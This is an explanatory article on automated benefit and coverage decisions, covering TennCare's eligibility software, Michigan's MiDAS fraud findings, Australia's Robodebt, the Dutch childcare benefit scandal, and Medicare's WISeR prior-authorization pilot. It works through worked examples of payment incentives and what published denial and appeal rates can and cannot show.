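The ruling decided only that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution's guarantee of due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs, explains that the judge ordered the two sides to mediate and would hold a hearing on relief if mediation failed. Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, also writing for the plaintiffs' side, expected the talks to cover the unlawful practices and the harm to individuals. The plaintiffs wanted TennCare to reinstate people until it could recheck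 their eligibility properly, and to tell them how to claim past benefits. They had not asked for damages.

In September 2024 the state asked the judge to clarify that his decision was not yet final, and the plaintiffs did not object. The *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) confirmed that neither side could appeal yet. The Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation* page still listed the case as ongoing in early 2026, and by late 2026 there appears to have been no final order on relief, and so no ruling on appeal. TennCare made most of the changes that people in Tennessee have seen so far, such as the new citation and the added SSI question, while the lawsuit was running.

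### Other states, and the work requirement due in January 2027

Every state has to check existing data at renewal, so every state runs eligibility software. In 2024, KFF Health News counted 25 states that had hired Deloitte for theirs. The others may not have Tennessee's faults, since each state has its own rules and its own old records to convert.

Most states will soon need that software to do more. Under the July 2025 federal budget law, most adults who have Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act's expansion must show, from January 1, 2027, that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or that they earn at least $580 a month. States may start earlier, and the federal government can give struggling states more time. Tennessee never adopted the expansion. Parents of children under 14, pregnant women and people who are "medically frail" are among those exempt. States must also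 renew coverage for the expansion group every six months, which doubles how often people can lose it over a form.

A state's system therefore has to work out who is subject to the rule, who is exempt and who has complied, and it should use existing data where it can. Wage records give only quarterly totals, arrive weeks late and usually omit hours. Suppose a woman starts a job in March and earns $1,200 that month, her only wages that quarter. A state that divided her quarterly total by three would credit her with $400 a month and conclude that she never reached $580. Medical frailty is even harder to determine, because somebody has to infer it from old claims or ask the patient to prove it.

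If the state cannot confirm compliance, it must give the person 30 days' notice and continue coverage during that time. Before ending coverage, it must also check whether the person qualifies on any other basis, which TEDS failed to do reliably. Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage within months. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers et al., 2019) surveyed the people the policy targeted and found that more than 95% already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A survey cannot establish each person's legal status, but this one suggests that most of the losses came from problems with reporting rather than from idleness.

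### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

TennCare treated an unanswered letter as a reason to end coverage, while Michigan's unemployment agency treated one as evidence of fraud. The agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared what workers and employers had reported. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could make a finding of fraud from a mismatch with no employee involved.

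In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, a federal lawsuit against companies that worked on MiDAS, claimants described how the system made fraud findings. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding work. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, the system automatically found that they had committed fraud. It also sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have been earning while receiving benefits. Anyone found to have committed fraud had to repay the money with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

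The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. Of the first 22,427 fully automatic ones it checked, 93% were wrong. The rate was 85% once it had reviewed all 40,195. Employees had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those still accused people who had not committed fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference between the rates does not measure what the employees contributed.

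Michigan stopped the automatic findings four months after claimants sued in federal court. The state argued for years that people could not sue it for damages, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, in addition to the roughly $21 million it had already refunded.

### Australia: an average treated as a debt

Australia made the averaging mistake on a national scale. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. The tax office holds yearly totals from employers. From 2015 the government compared the two to look for overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If a person did not explain a difference to Centrelink's satisfaction, the agency divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

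A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She earns $26,000 over the first 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Robodebt's method divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. She was due the full $600 on her real income of zero, but would have been due $150 on an income of $1,000. The method therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the half-year, although she owes nothing. The government could also add a 10% recovery fee. The method was accurate for people in steady work, such as someone who really did earn $1,000 every fortnight, and worst for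 people who moved in and out of jobs, who are the most likely to need the benefit.

Before Robodebt, an official who saw a mismatch often asked the employer for the fortnightly figures. Under the scheme, Centrelink left it to the recipient to provide them, which might mean finding payslips from a job that had ended years earlier.

The government stopped using averaging as the only proof of a debt in November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. In 2021, a federal judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts, and paid A$112 million in an initial class-action settlement.

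In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. It also found that the proposal put to cabinet did not disclose the problem. Individual challenges had not stopped the scheme. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a court, but the department did not appeal and went on using averages for everyone else. The commission's evidence about what officials knew led the claimants to reopen their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

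### What the Dutch checkers were told

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit claims by the risk that they were wrong, with nationality among the factors. An employee reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the employee received no information about why a claim had scored highly. The reviewer therefore did not know what to look for and could clear a family only by finding everything in order. Parents had to prove every payment. Under the authority's reading of the law, one missing document or a small unpaid share of the fees could require parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

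### Who had to prove what

| System | What the person had to prove | How long correction took | What ended the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEDS, Tennessee | That they still qualified, and that their appeal raised a valid dispute | Up to four years for the missing markers; a final remedy still pending | TennCare fixed faults one by one, several of them during the lawsuit |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Within ten days, that a mismatch was not fraud | Almost two years to stop, four to finish the review, nine to agree compensation | The agency dropped automatic findings after claimants sued |
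| Robodebt, Australia | What they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes years before | Over four years to stop, ten to the second settlement | The government conceded a test case |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | That they had made and documented every payment | At least six years to the change in the law's reading; compensation took years more | The highest administrative court dropped the all-or-nothing reading in 2019, after pressure from parents, journalists and members of parliament |

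In all four countries or states, the agency had evidence that was weak by itself (an unanswered letter, a mismatch, an average or a score) and asked the person to disprove what the evidence seemed to show. That can be reasonable when the person has the information and the agency does not, as with last month's rent. It was not reasonable to ask Caudill to prove that she received SSI, which the federal government could confirm, or to ask an Australian for payslips that an employer might still have had on file.

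The cases differ in how much a human check would have helped. An official with one payslip could have seen that the Australian woman had no debt. The Dutch system already had a human reviewer, but that reviewer needed to know the reason for the score. In Tennessee, an employee would have needed to know where to find the missing marker. The employee who looked in the "normal place" for Guyton's son found nothing and got the case wrong.

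Individual appeals corrected individual cases but seldom the system, because an agency can concede to people who complain and keep applying the same rule to everyone else. The practice ended, or began to end, when lawyers brought a case covering everyone affected, or when a test case threatened to have the same effect.

### Signs of failure

A jump in closures for paperwork reasons is the easiest sign to see from outside, because states report how many people lose Medicaid for failing to return paperwork and how many lose it because they no longer qualify. A high share of paperwork closures is weak evidence by itself because it is common. KFF found that about 69% of the people who lost Medicaid after the pandemic freeze ended in 2023 lost it for procedural reasons. A sudden rise after a software change is stronger evidence, particularly if it affects one category or one county. An examiner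 can then count how many of these people regain coverage. If an agency closes 1,000 cases over missing papers and 400 of the people are covered again within 90 days, most of the 400 probably qualified all along.

To check the notices, the examiner can give 50 of them, chosen at random, to someone outside the agency. That reader should be able to state which fact the agency relied on, such as a monthly income of $1,100 or a household of three, and what document would disprove it. With TennCare's old notices, the reader could often have done neither. The same test works for a debt letter, which should show the income assumed for each period and where the figure came from.

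The third sign is a correction that comes only after a lawyer is involved. Johnny Walker, another TennCare member on SSI, lost his coverage in July 2019. TennCare closed his appeal as late and refused his new application. His lawyers wrote on October 10, and TennCare restored his coverage the next day. It reinstated Journey Cottle, a child with leukaemia, two days after a similar letter. These people took part in the lawsuit because lawyers had found them, so their cases cannot show how often TennCare corrected mistakes without a lawyer's involvement. A letter also did not always work quickly. Hill's lawyers wrote in June 2019, and he waited until the following April. But Walker's case took a day once somebody checked the right record, and the government already had all the information in the letter. An examiner who finds several such cases should ask the agency to identify everyone else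 affected by the same fault and to say when it started looking for them.

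## What is the reviewer paid for? Medicare's WISeR pilot and the contractor eviCore

The Tennessee court record contains no sign that anyone earned more when TEDS ended a person's coverage. Under Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, private companies review requests and bills for certain treatments and earn money only from those they refuse. CMS has published its rules for paying the companies, so one can calculate how much a company earns from a refusal. It is harder to establish whether the money changes the companies' decisions. ProPublica reported on a software setting at another review company, eviCore, that could raise refusals without changing how any doctor judges a case.

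### What WISeR covers

Before WISeR, Original Medicare required advance approval for only a few services, including certain hospital outpatient procedures and repeated ambulance rides, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. WISeR added 13 more in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The most common is the epidural steroid injection, a treatment for back pain. Others include implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees and, in some of these states, skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal.

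CMS explains in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it chose services that have published coverage criteria, can harm patients if misused, and may have a history of fraud or waste. It left out emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers.

Each state has one private vendor. According to CMS, WISeR is the first pilot from its innovation centre in which technology companies are the only participants. CMS encourages them to use AI but has disclosed little about their systems. Software may approve a request by itself, and CMS wants automatic approvals "wherever possible", but a clinician must review every refusal.

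### From request to payment

Suppose a doctor in Ohio recommends an epidural injection for a 70-year-old man. According to GAO's legal decision on the pilot, she has three options. She can send a request to the vendor, or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards it to the vendor. She can also give the injection without asking and submit a claim, which the contractor holds while the vendor checks the patient's records.

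Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor who takes the last option has 45 days to supply the records, and the contractor denies the claim if she doesn't. A doctor who skips prior authorization therefore still goes through the vendor's review, and she treats the patient before she knows whether Medicare will pay.

The vendor should answer an advance request within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. An approval is valid for 120 days, and the contractor will generally pay the claim. If the vendor refuses, the contractor denies any claim for the service. The vendor may refuse because the patient does not meet Medicare's criteria or because the request contains technical errors.

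If a request is refused, the doctor can resubmit it as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. She can also give the injection anyway, after warning the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. When she bills for it, the contractor denies the claim, and she or the patient can then appeal. Neither can appeal before that, so a patient who can't risk the bill depends on the doctor to keep resubmitting.

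The contractor follows the vendor's decision on every route, so the vendor is a gatekeeper. The vendor's software is also a gatekeeper if the vendor's clinicians rarely overrule it, but neither CMS nor the vendors appear to have published how often they do.

### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays its regional contractors the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. It pays WISeR vendors a share of averted expenditure, the money Medicare does not spend because they refused a request. For a request refused in advance, CMS calculates the payment in four steps.

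1. It starts with a regional benchmark, the average amount that Medicare paid in the state over the previous 12 months when a patient had the service. The patient's own share of the cost does not count.
2. It reduces the benchmark by the share of claims for that service that the regional contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because Medicare was already saving that money. CMS calls this reduction the WISeR Discount.
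3. It takes 25% of the result.
4. It multiplies that by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's quality score.

When the vendor reviews a bill after treatment, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on that claim instead of the benchmark.

The vendor earns nothing for an approval. It also earns nothing for a refusal if it approves the request after a resubmission within 120 days, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. If CMS has already paid the vendor by then, CMS takes the money back.

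Suppose the benchmark is $1,000, doctors or patients appeal 18% of refusals, and 95% of those appeals succeed. The reviewer would then earn nothing on about 17% of refusals. The appeal and success rates come from Medicare Advantage and are only illustrative. The table shows the average value of a refusal for a service whose claims the contractors never denied in 2025, and for one where they denied 20%.

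| | No earlier denials | 20% denied in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark after the WISeR Discount | $1,000 | $800 |
| Vendor's 25% share | $250 | $200 |
| Average after successful appeals | $207 | $166 |
| Average after the largest quality cut | $187 | $149 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, points out that the quality cut is small. The quality score by itself is a weak deterrent, because a vendor that took the full 10% cut could make up the loss by refusing 11% more requests.

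The price of the service has a much larger effect. Under the same assumptions, refusing a $20,000 implant would be worth about $4,100, although reviewing it might take no longer than reviewing an injection.

### Resubmissions, audits and exemptions

The sum leaves out resubmissions, which probably matter more than appeals because the patient does not have to have the treatment first. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report on Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed at first (22 of every 38).

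If the physicians looked at the files before any refusal went out, human review in Texas was preventing many refusals. If they looked only afterward, the vendor lost its payment on 58% of its initial refusals, and the average refusal of a $1,000 service was worth about $87 to the vendor instead of $207. Either way, about 16% of requests remained refused. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90%, but they review many kinds of care, whereas WISeR covers only services that CMS suspects of waste.

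A vendor also pays for every review, including repeated reviews of the same request. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this encourages accurate first decisions, because a vendor can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. (By the guide's definitions, a request made 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so a second payment seems possible.) The argument works if the doctor persists, but if she gives up, the vendor has paid for one review and keeps its full share, whether or not the refusal was right.

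Only an audit can catch a wrong refusal that nobody contests. CMS says it will audit the vendors regularly, and it can withhold their payments or remove them from the pilot. Removal would be a far stronger penalty than a 10% cut, since the pilot runs until the end of 2031. But the threat of removal deters vendors only if they expect CMS to find their mistakes and act on them. In a June 2026 letter, House Democrats asked CMS when it would publish its first audit (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026).

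The exemption programme gives vendors reasons both to keep reviewing doctors and to exempt them. Since July 2026, doctors who have made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved can become exempt from review for at least a year. A vendor earns nothing from an exempt doctor's advance requests, so it has a reason to keep doctors below 90%. But if it refuses only one in ten of a doctor's $1,000 requests, it earns about $21 per request, which may not cover the cost of review. It might prefer to exempt that doctor and concentrate on those whose requests fail more often, as CMS intends.

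The formula also pays vendors nothing for requests that doctors never make. CMS requires vendors to teach doctors the coverage criteria, but if a vendor did this so well that doctors stopped ordering unnecessary injections, Medicare would save money and the vendor would earn nothing from it. The vendor's financial incentive to deny a request is strongest when the case is doubtful, the service is expensive and the doctor is unlikely to try again.

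### The first months

Most of what is known about the start of the pilot comes from EFF's lawsuit. The group released about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 more in October. According to EFF, vendors failed to answer a significant number of requests within 72 hours, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

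These numbers alone do not show how many patients should have been approved, because doctors were new to the process and vendors can refuse requests for faulty paperwork as well as on medical grounds. But CMS was concerned too, and between January and March it wrote to four of the six vendors. Hanson describes the letters and the replies.

| Vendor | What CMS objected to | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
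| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | Doctors and patients had received no decision letters | It blamed a late start and technical faults, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington | Letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
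| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal, due in early January, was still not working by February 5 | None in the released records |

CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. EFF names Virtix as the vendor that had to submit such a plan, so CMS may have required one from each company.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. Because CMS had decided not to delay the start, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It is unclear how long this lasted, but some features were still unfinished in April. A vendor that approves everything earns nothing, so Innovaccer had a financial reason to finish quickly.

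Doctors in Ohio nevertheless complained in March about long waits. One reported that some cases had gone more than a month and a half without a tracking number, which a doctor needs to bill for an approved service. The regional contractor's computers normally create this number within 36 hours. A patient can therefore wait for weeks even though nobody has refused the request.

The most detailed figures on waiting come from Washington State. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a document from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, includes the results of an April survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association. Waits rose from about two weeks to between four and eight weeks, though the document describes these as waits for approval in one place and waits for the procedure in another. In the University of Washington's hospitals, answers to requests took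 15 to 20 days on average. Hospitals also said they had added staff to handle the requests.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman, has severe back pain, and his doctor recommended an epidural injection in February. He received a refusal on March 4 and an approval on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. Virtix should earn nothing from the refusal because it was reversed, but Edgerly could not drive or leave the house while he waited.

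Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, so neither is a neutral source. But the contractors' status reports and CMS's own letters also recorded late answers. Patients elsewhere had similar trouble. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher who learned only after a two-and-a-half-hour drive that his usual injection needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later.

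### Fewer procedures

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used electronic health records to compare Original Medicare patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country. In the first six months, epidural injections fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of the services that CMS had planned to include but never did was not significantly different, so the review requirement probably caused the drop.

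Unadjusted figures in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, show that epidural injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. About two-thirds of that gap therefore came from growth outside the pilot states.

The effect on injections also faded, from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Vendors may have fixed their early faults, or doctors may have learned what to write in a request. The effect on other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Neprash says the study can't show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of the vendors' pay from that of prior authorization, because every pilot state introduced both at once.

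### The case for the pilot

CMS has a real problem with wasteful spending. When it invited companies to apply, it cited an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. It also points to law-enforcement cases in which providers billed Medicare for expensive skin substitutes or nerve stimulators that patients did not need. Unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so a correct refusal may protect the patient as well as the budget. And because CMS pays the companies a share of the savings, it does not pay for reviews that save nothing.

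CMS's main assurance about wrong refusals is that a clinician must confirm each one. CMS has not published how long these clinicians spend on a file or what they read, and the experience at Cigna is a reason to ask. The clinicians work for a company that earns more when they confirm a refusal, although their own pay may not depend on it.

CMS told members of Congress that vendors were deciding requests within about one to three days. The House Democrats replied that this figure seemed to leave out the time a doctor waits for the tracking number. Both statements could be true of the same request, but the status reports show that vendors often missed the limit even for the part of the process they handle.

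The vendors mostly blamed the delays on a rushed start, which is plausible. A late letter does not increase a vendor's pay and can lower the vendor's quality score, so the delays are poor evidence that profit was driving decisions. Virtix's refusal rate is more relevant, and CMS itself questioned the pattern there. CMS also acted within weeks of the launch, and in April it postponed two further services to allow more time to prepare. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

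### GAO's decision and the votes in Congress

The Congressional Review Act requires federal agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect. CMS's parent department did not send the notice announcing WISeR because it considered the notice to be guidance. In May 2026 GAO decided that the notice was a rule because it substantially affects the rights of doctors and patients. The notice requires doctors in six states to submit to a new review, which could change whether Medicare pays them. GAO also wrote that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the vendors.

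GAO cannot cancel a rule, but its decision let Democrats seek a repeal vote under procedures that prevent a filibuster. The Senate rejected the attempt 46 to 50 in a party-line vote on July 16 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

Opposition to the pilot is bipartisan. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in Original Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary funding law that left the pilot running and expires on December 11, 2026. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) considers another temporary extension the most likely outcome, probably into February or March. WISeR would presumably continue unless Congress added a ban.

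The pilot's prospects will change on January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. A task force of House Democrats has already recommended ending it. CMS has said it may add services and regions. A planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delaying these services could do much more harm than delaying a knee operation.

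### eviCore's adjustable threshold

A company can get more refusals from its clinicians by sending them more files to review. The targets for naviHealth's coordinators may have had this effect. In 2024, ProPublica described a way of doing this at eviCore, a Cigna-owned company that reviews prior authorization requests for many insurers. Former employees said its software estimates how likely each request is to be approved. The software automatically approves requests above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. It cannot refuse a request, but eviCore can move the threshold, which some insiders called "the dial". Under some of its contracts, eviCore earns more when an insurer's medical spending falls.

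Suppose eviCore receives 10,000 requests and sends 15% of them to reviewers, who refuse 20% of those they see, or 300 requests. If eviCore raises the threshold so that 25% go to review, and the reviewers still refuse 20%, they refuse 500. No reviewer has become stricter, and an examiner who looked only at the reviewers would find the same refusal rate.

The real increase would probably be smaller. The software rated the extra 1,000 requests as fairly likely to pass, so reviewers might refuse only a tenth of them. Refusals would then rise from 300 to 400. Some patients who would have been approved immediately would also have to wait for approval.

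eviCore replied that it uses the software only to speed up approvals and reduce paperwork for doctors, and that its decisions follow current medical evidence. This is compatible with what the former employees said, because software that approves 7,500 requests immediately does save time, even if a different setting would have approved 8,500. A company can also have a good reason to raise the threshold, for example if it finds that the software has been approving unnecessary scans.

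WISeR vendors may face the same choice. Cohere, the vendor in Texas, has supplied an insurer with software that approves requests above a set probability, but it is not public whether Cohere uses the same method for Medicare. Suppose a clinician's review costs a vendor $30. If a refusal is worth $207, the vendor makes money by reviewing requests with more than about a 15% chance of refusal. For the $20,000 implant, review makes money even if the chance is below 1%. A vendor that cared only about profit would therefore approve most injections automatically and review nearly every implant. A careful regulator might do the same, since an unnecessary implant wastes more money and can do more harm.

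A company that is paid a flat fee for each request has the opposite incentive. Each review costs it money and adds no revenue, so it gains by approving more requests automatically, including some that it should have checked.

### Separating pay from judgement

An examiner needs a log of every change to the threshold, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. If a company raised the threshold because an audit found unnecessary scans, the log should include which audit. An increase shortly before the end of a quarter in which savings had fallen short was probably made for financial reasons. The examiner also needs to know refusals as a share of all requests, not only of those that reached a reviewer.

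If a company reviews requests under both flat fees and savings-based contracts, the examiner can compare refusal rates for similar patients under each. If reviewers apply the same criteria but refuse 4% of knee scan requests under one contract and 7% under the other, the contract is the most likely explanation. This comparison isn't possible in WISeR because CMS pays all six vendors by the same formula. But CMS pays them more for some services than for others, so it could check whether they refuse equally strong requests more often when the service is expensive.

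The most useful WISeR files to review are the uncontested refusals, because they earn the vendor money and no appeal will correct them. CMS could mix 200 of them with 200 approvals, remove the vendor's decisions, and give the files to clinicians who do not work for the vendor. Honest mistakes should occur in both groups. If the clinicians found that 60 of the refused patients met Medicare's criteria and only 5 of the approved patients did not, the vendor would be making far more of the mistakes that earn it money.

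## What do denial and appeal figures show?

Patients, reporters and legislators usually have only three published percentages, although CMS could order an independent review of denials that nobody appealed. The denial rate is the share of requests an insurer denies, the appeal rate is the share of denials that someone appeals, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reverses. A high overturn rate does not by itself prove that most denials were wrong or that an algorithm was, though people often take it as proof.

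### One month of requests

The best recent figures come from two reports that the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) published in June 2026. The reports examine requests for admission to post-acute care that 19 Medicare Advantage companies handled in June 2024. These companies had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in nursing homes.

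The table combines figures from two HHS OIG reports, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* from Becker's Payer Issues. Of the OIG reports, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two more expensive settings.

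| | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Refusals appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed refusals reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Requests refused by naviHealth | 14% | 68% | 73% |

naviHealth, the UnitedHealth company that runs nH Predict, handled half of the nursing-facility requests and more than a third of the others. Insurers that reviewed nursing-facility requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, the insurers reversed 97%.

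The averages combine companies with very different refusal rates. One insurer refused 0.4% of nursing-facility requests and another refused 23%. UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, Humana 54% and CVS 51%, while the 16 smaller companies refused 41%. CVS refused 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, the highest rate among the three larger companies.

Insurers refused 40% of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. These residents have usually been in hospital and temporarily need more intensive care than their home normally provides. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, had asked for the investigation. Its *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that some insurers thought the residents could go back to their old beds and receive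 occasional nursing or outpatient therapy. Others thought that some residents were too ill or confused to benefit from daily therapy.

AHCA/NCAL's *ICYMI*, a bulletin from the main nursing-home trade group, misreports the 40% as the refusal rate for all skilled nursing requests. Judging by the rounded rates, residents made only about one in 30 of those requests.

### What 120 refusals can tell us

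At the average rates, insurers refuse 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appeal about 22 of these refusals and don't contest the other 98. The insurers reverse about 21 of the refusals that are appealed.

The estimates below assume for now that every reversal corrects a mistake and that every refusal upheld on appeal was right. If all 98 refusals that nobody appealed were right too, the insurers wrongly refused 21 of the 120, or 17%. If all 98 were wrong, they wrongly refused 119, or 99%. The published rates are consistent with any share in between. The range is 82 percentage points wide because those 98 refusals are 82% of the total, so a higher overturn rate would shift the range without narrowing it. The same calculation gives 13% to 82% for rehabilitation hospitals and 13% to 77% for long-term care hospitals.

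Where the truth lies within the range depends on who appeals. Each row below produces 22 appeals and 21 reversals.

| Wrong refusals among the 120 | Wrong refusals appealed | Right refusals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (25%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 1 of 90 (1%) |
| 60 (50%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| 114 (95%) | 21 of 114 (18%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The 95% overturn rate is probably not the share of all refusals that were wrong. The two would match only if people appealed right and wrong refusals equally often, as in the last row, which is unlikely. An appeal takes up hospital staff time and can keep the patient in a hospital bed for days, so doctors are more likely to file one when the case is strong. But even a strong case may go unappealed if, for example, the patient has dementia and no family nearby to press it.

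The inspector general's office has directly measured the share of wrong refusals once, for a 2022 report. Its reviewers reread a sample of prior authorization refusals from June 2019 and judged that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered every kind of service, so the 13% can't be applied to nursing facilities. Medicare Advantage insurers were then reversing more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed, so a high reversal rate on appeal can occur even when most refusals are correct.

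### New paperwork and other reasons to reverse

Suppose a hospital requests a nursing-facility stay for the 78-year-old woman with the broken hip but forgets to attach the therapist's notes. The reviewer denies the request. The hospital appeals with the notes, which show that she cannot stand without two people's help, and the insurer approves the stay. She was entitled to it all along, but the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly. AHIP, the insurers' association, complained that the inspector general's reports did not account for missing documents of this kind.

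KFF suggests that plans may also reverse refusals to protect their star ratings (public quality scores), which suffer when an independent reviewer disagrees with a refusal the plan has upheld. When few people appeal, a plan may find it easier to give in to those who do. Some reversals would then not mean that the original refusal was wrong, and the true share of wrong refusals could be even lower than 17%.

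Neither explanation does much to justify the refusals. If the notes were missing, the insurer could have asked for them before it refused. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that it had reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility refusals that people appealed. A company that reverses nearly every appealed refusal is either deciding without the records it needs or issuing refusals it does not expect to defend.

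Missing paperwork also doesn't easily explain why insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for nursing facilities but only 36% for long-term care hospitals, since hospitals prepare the requests for both. Perhaps a larger share of the refusals for long-term care hospitals were right. Insurers may also resist appeals over these stays more strongly because they are more expensive. Original Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023, compared with $16,000 for a stay in a nursing facility.

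The insurers have a point about waste in post-acute care. Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, cited the inspector general's own 2018 estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. The estimate was based on a sample of cases, and the payments date from 2013, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*. Some refusals of rehabilitation hospital stays are therefore probably correct, though the estimate doesn't identify which ones.

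### Why denial rates are hard to compare

An insurer's denial rate depends on which services it requires people to get approved in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that Medicare Advantage plans refused 7.7% of requests in 2024, wholly or in part. People appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. KFF also gives the number of requests per member at each large company. Multiplying that number by the company's denial rate gives its denials per member, and ranking the companies by this figure produces a different order than ranking them by denial rate.

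| Insurer | Requests per member | Requests refused | Refusals per 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | about 130 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | about 130 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | about 130 |
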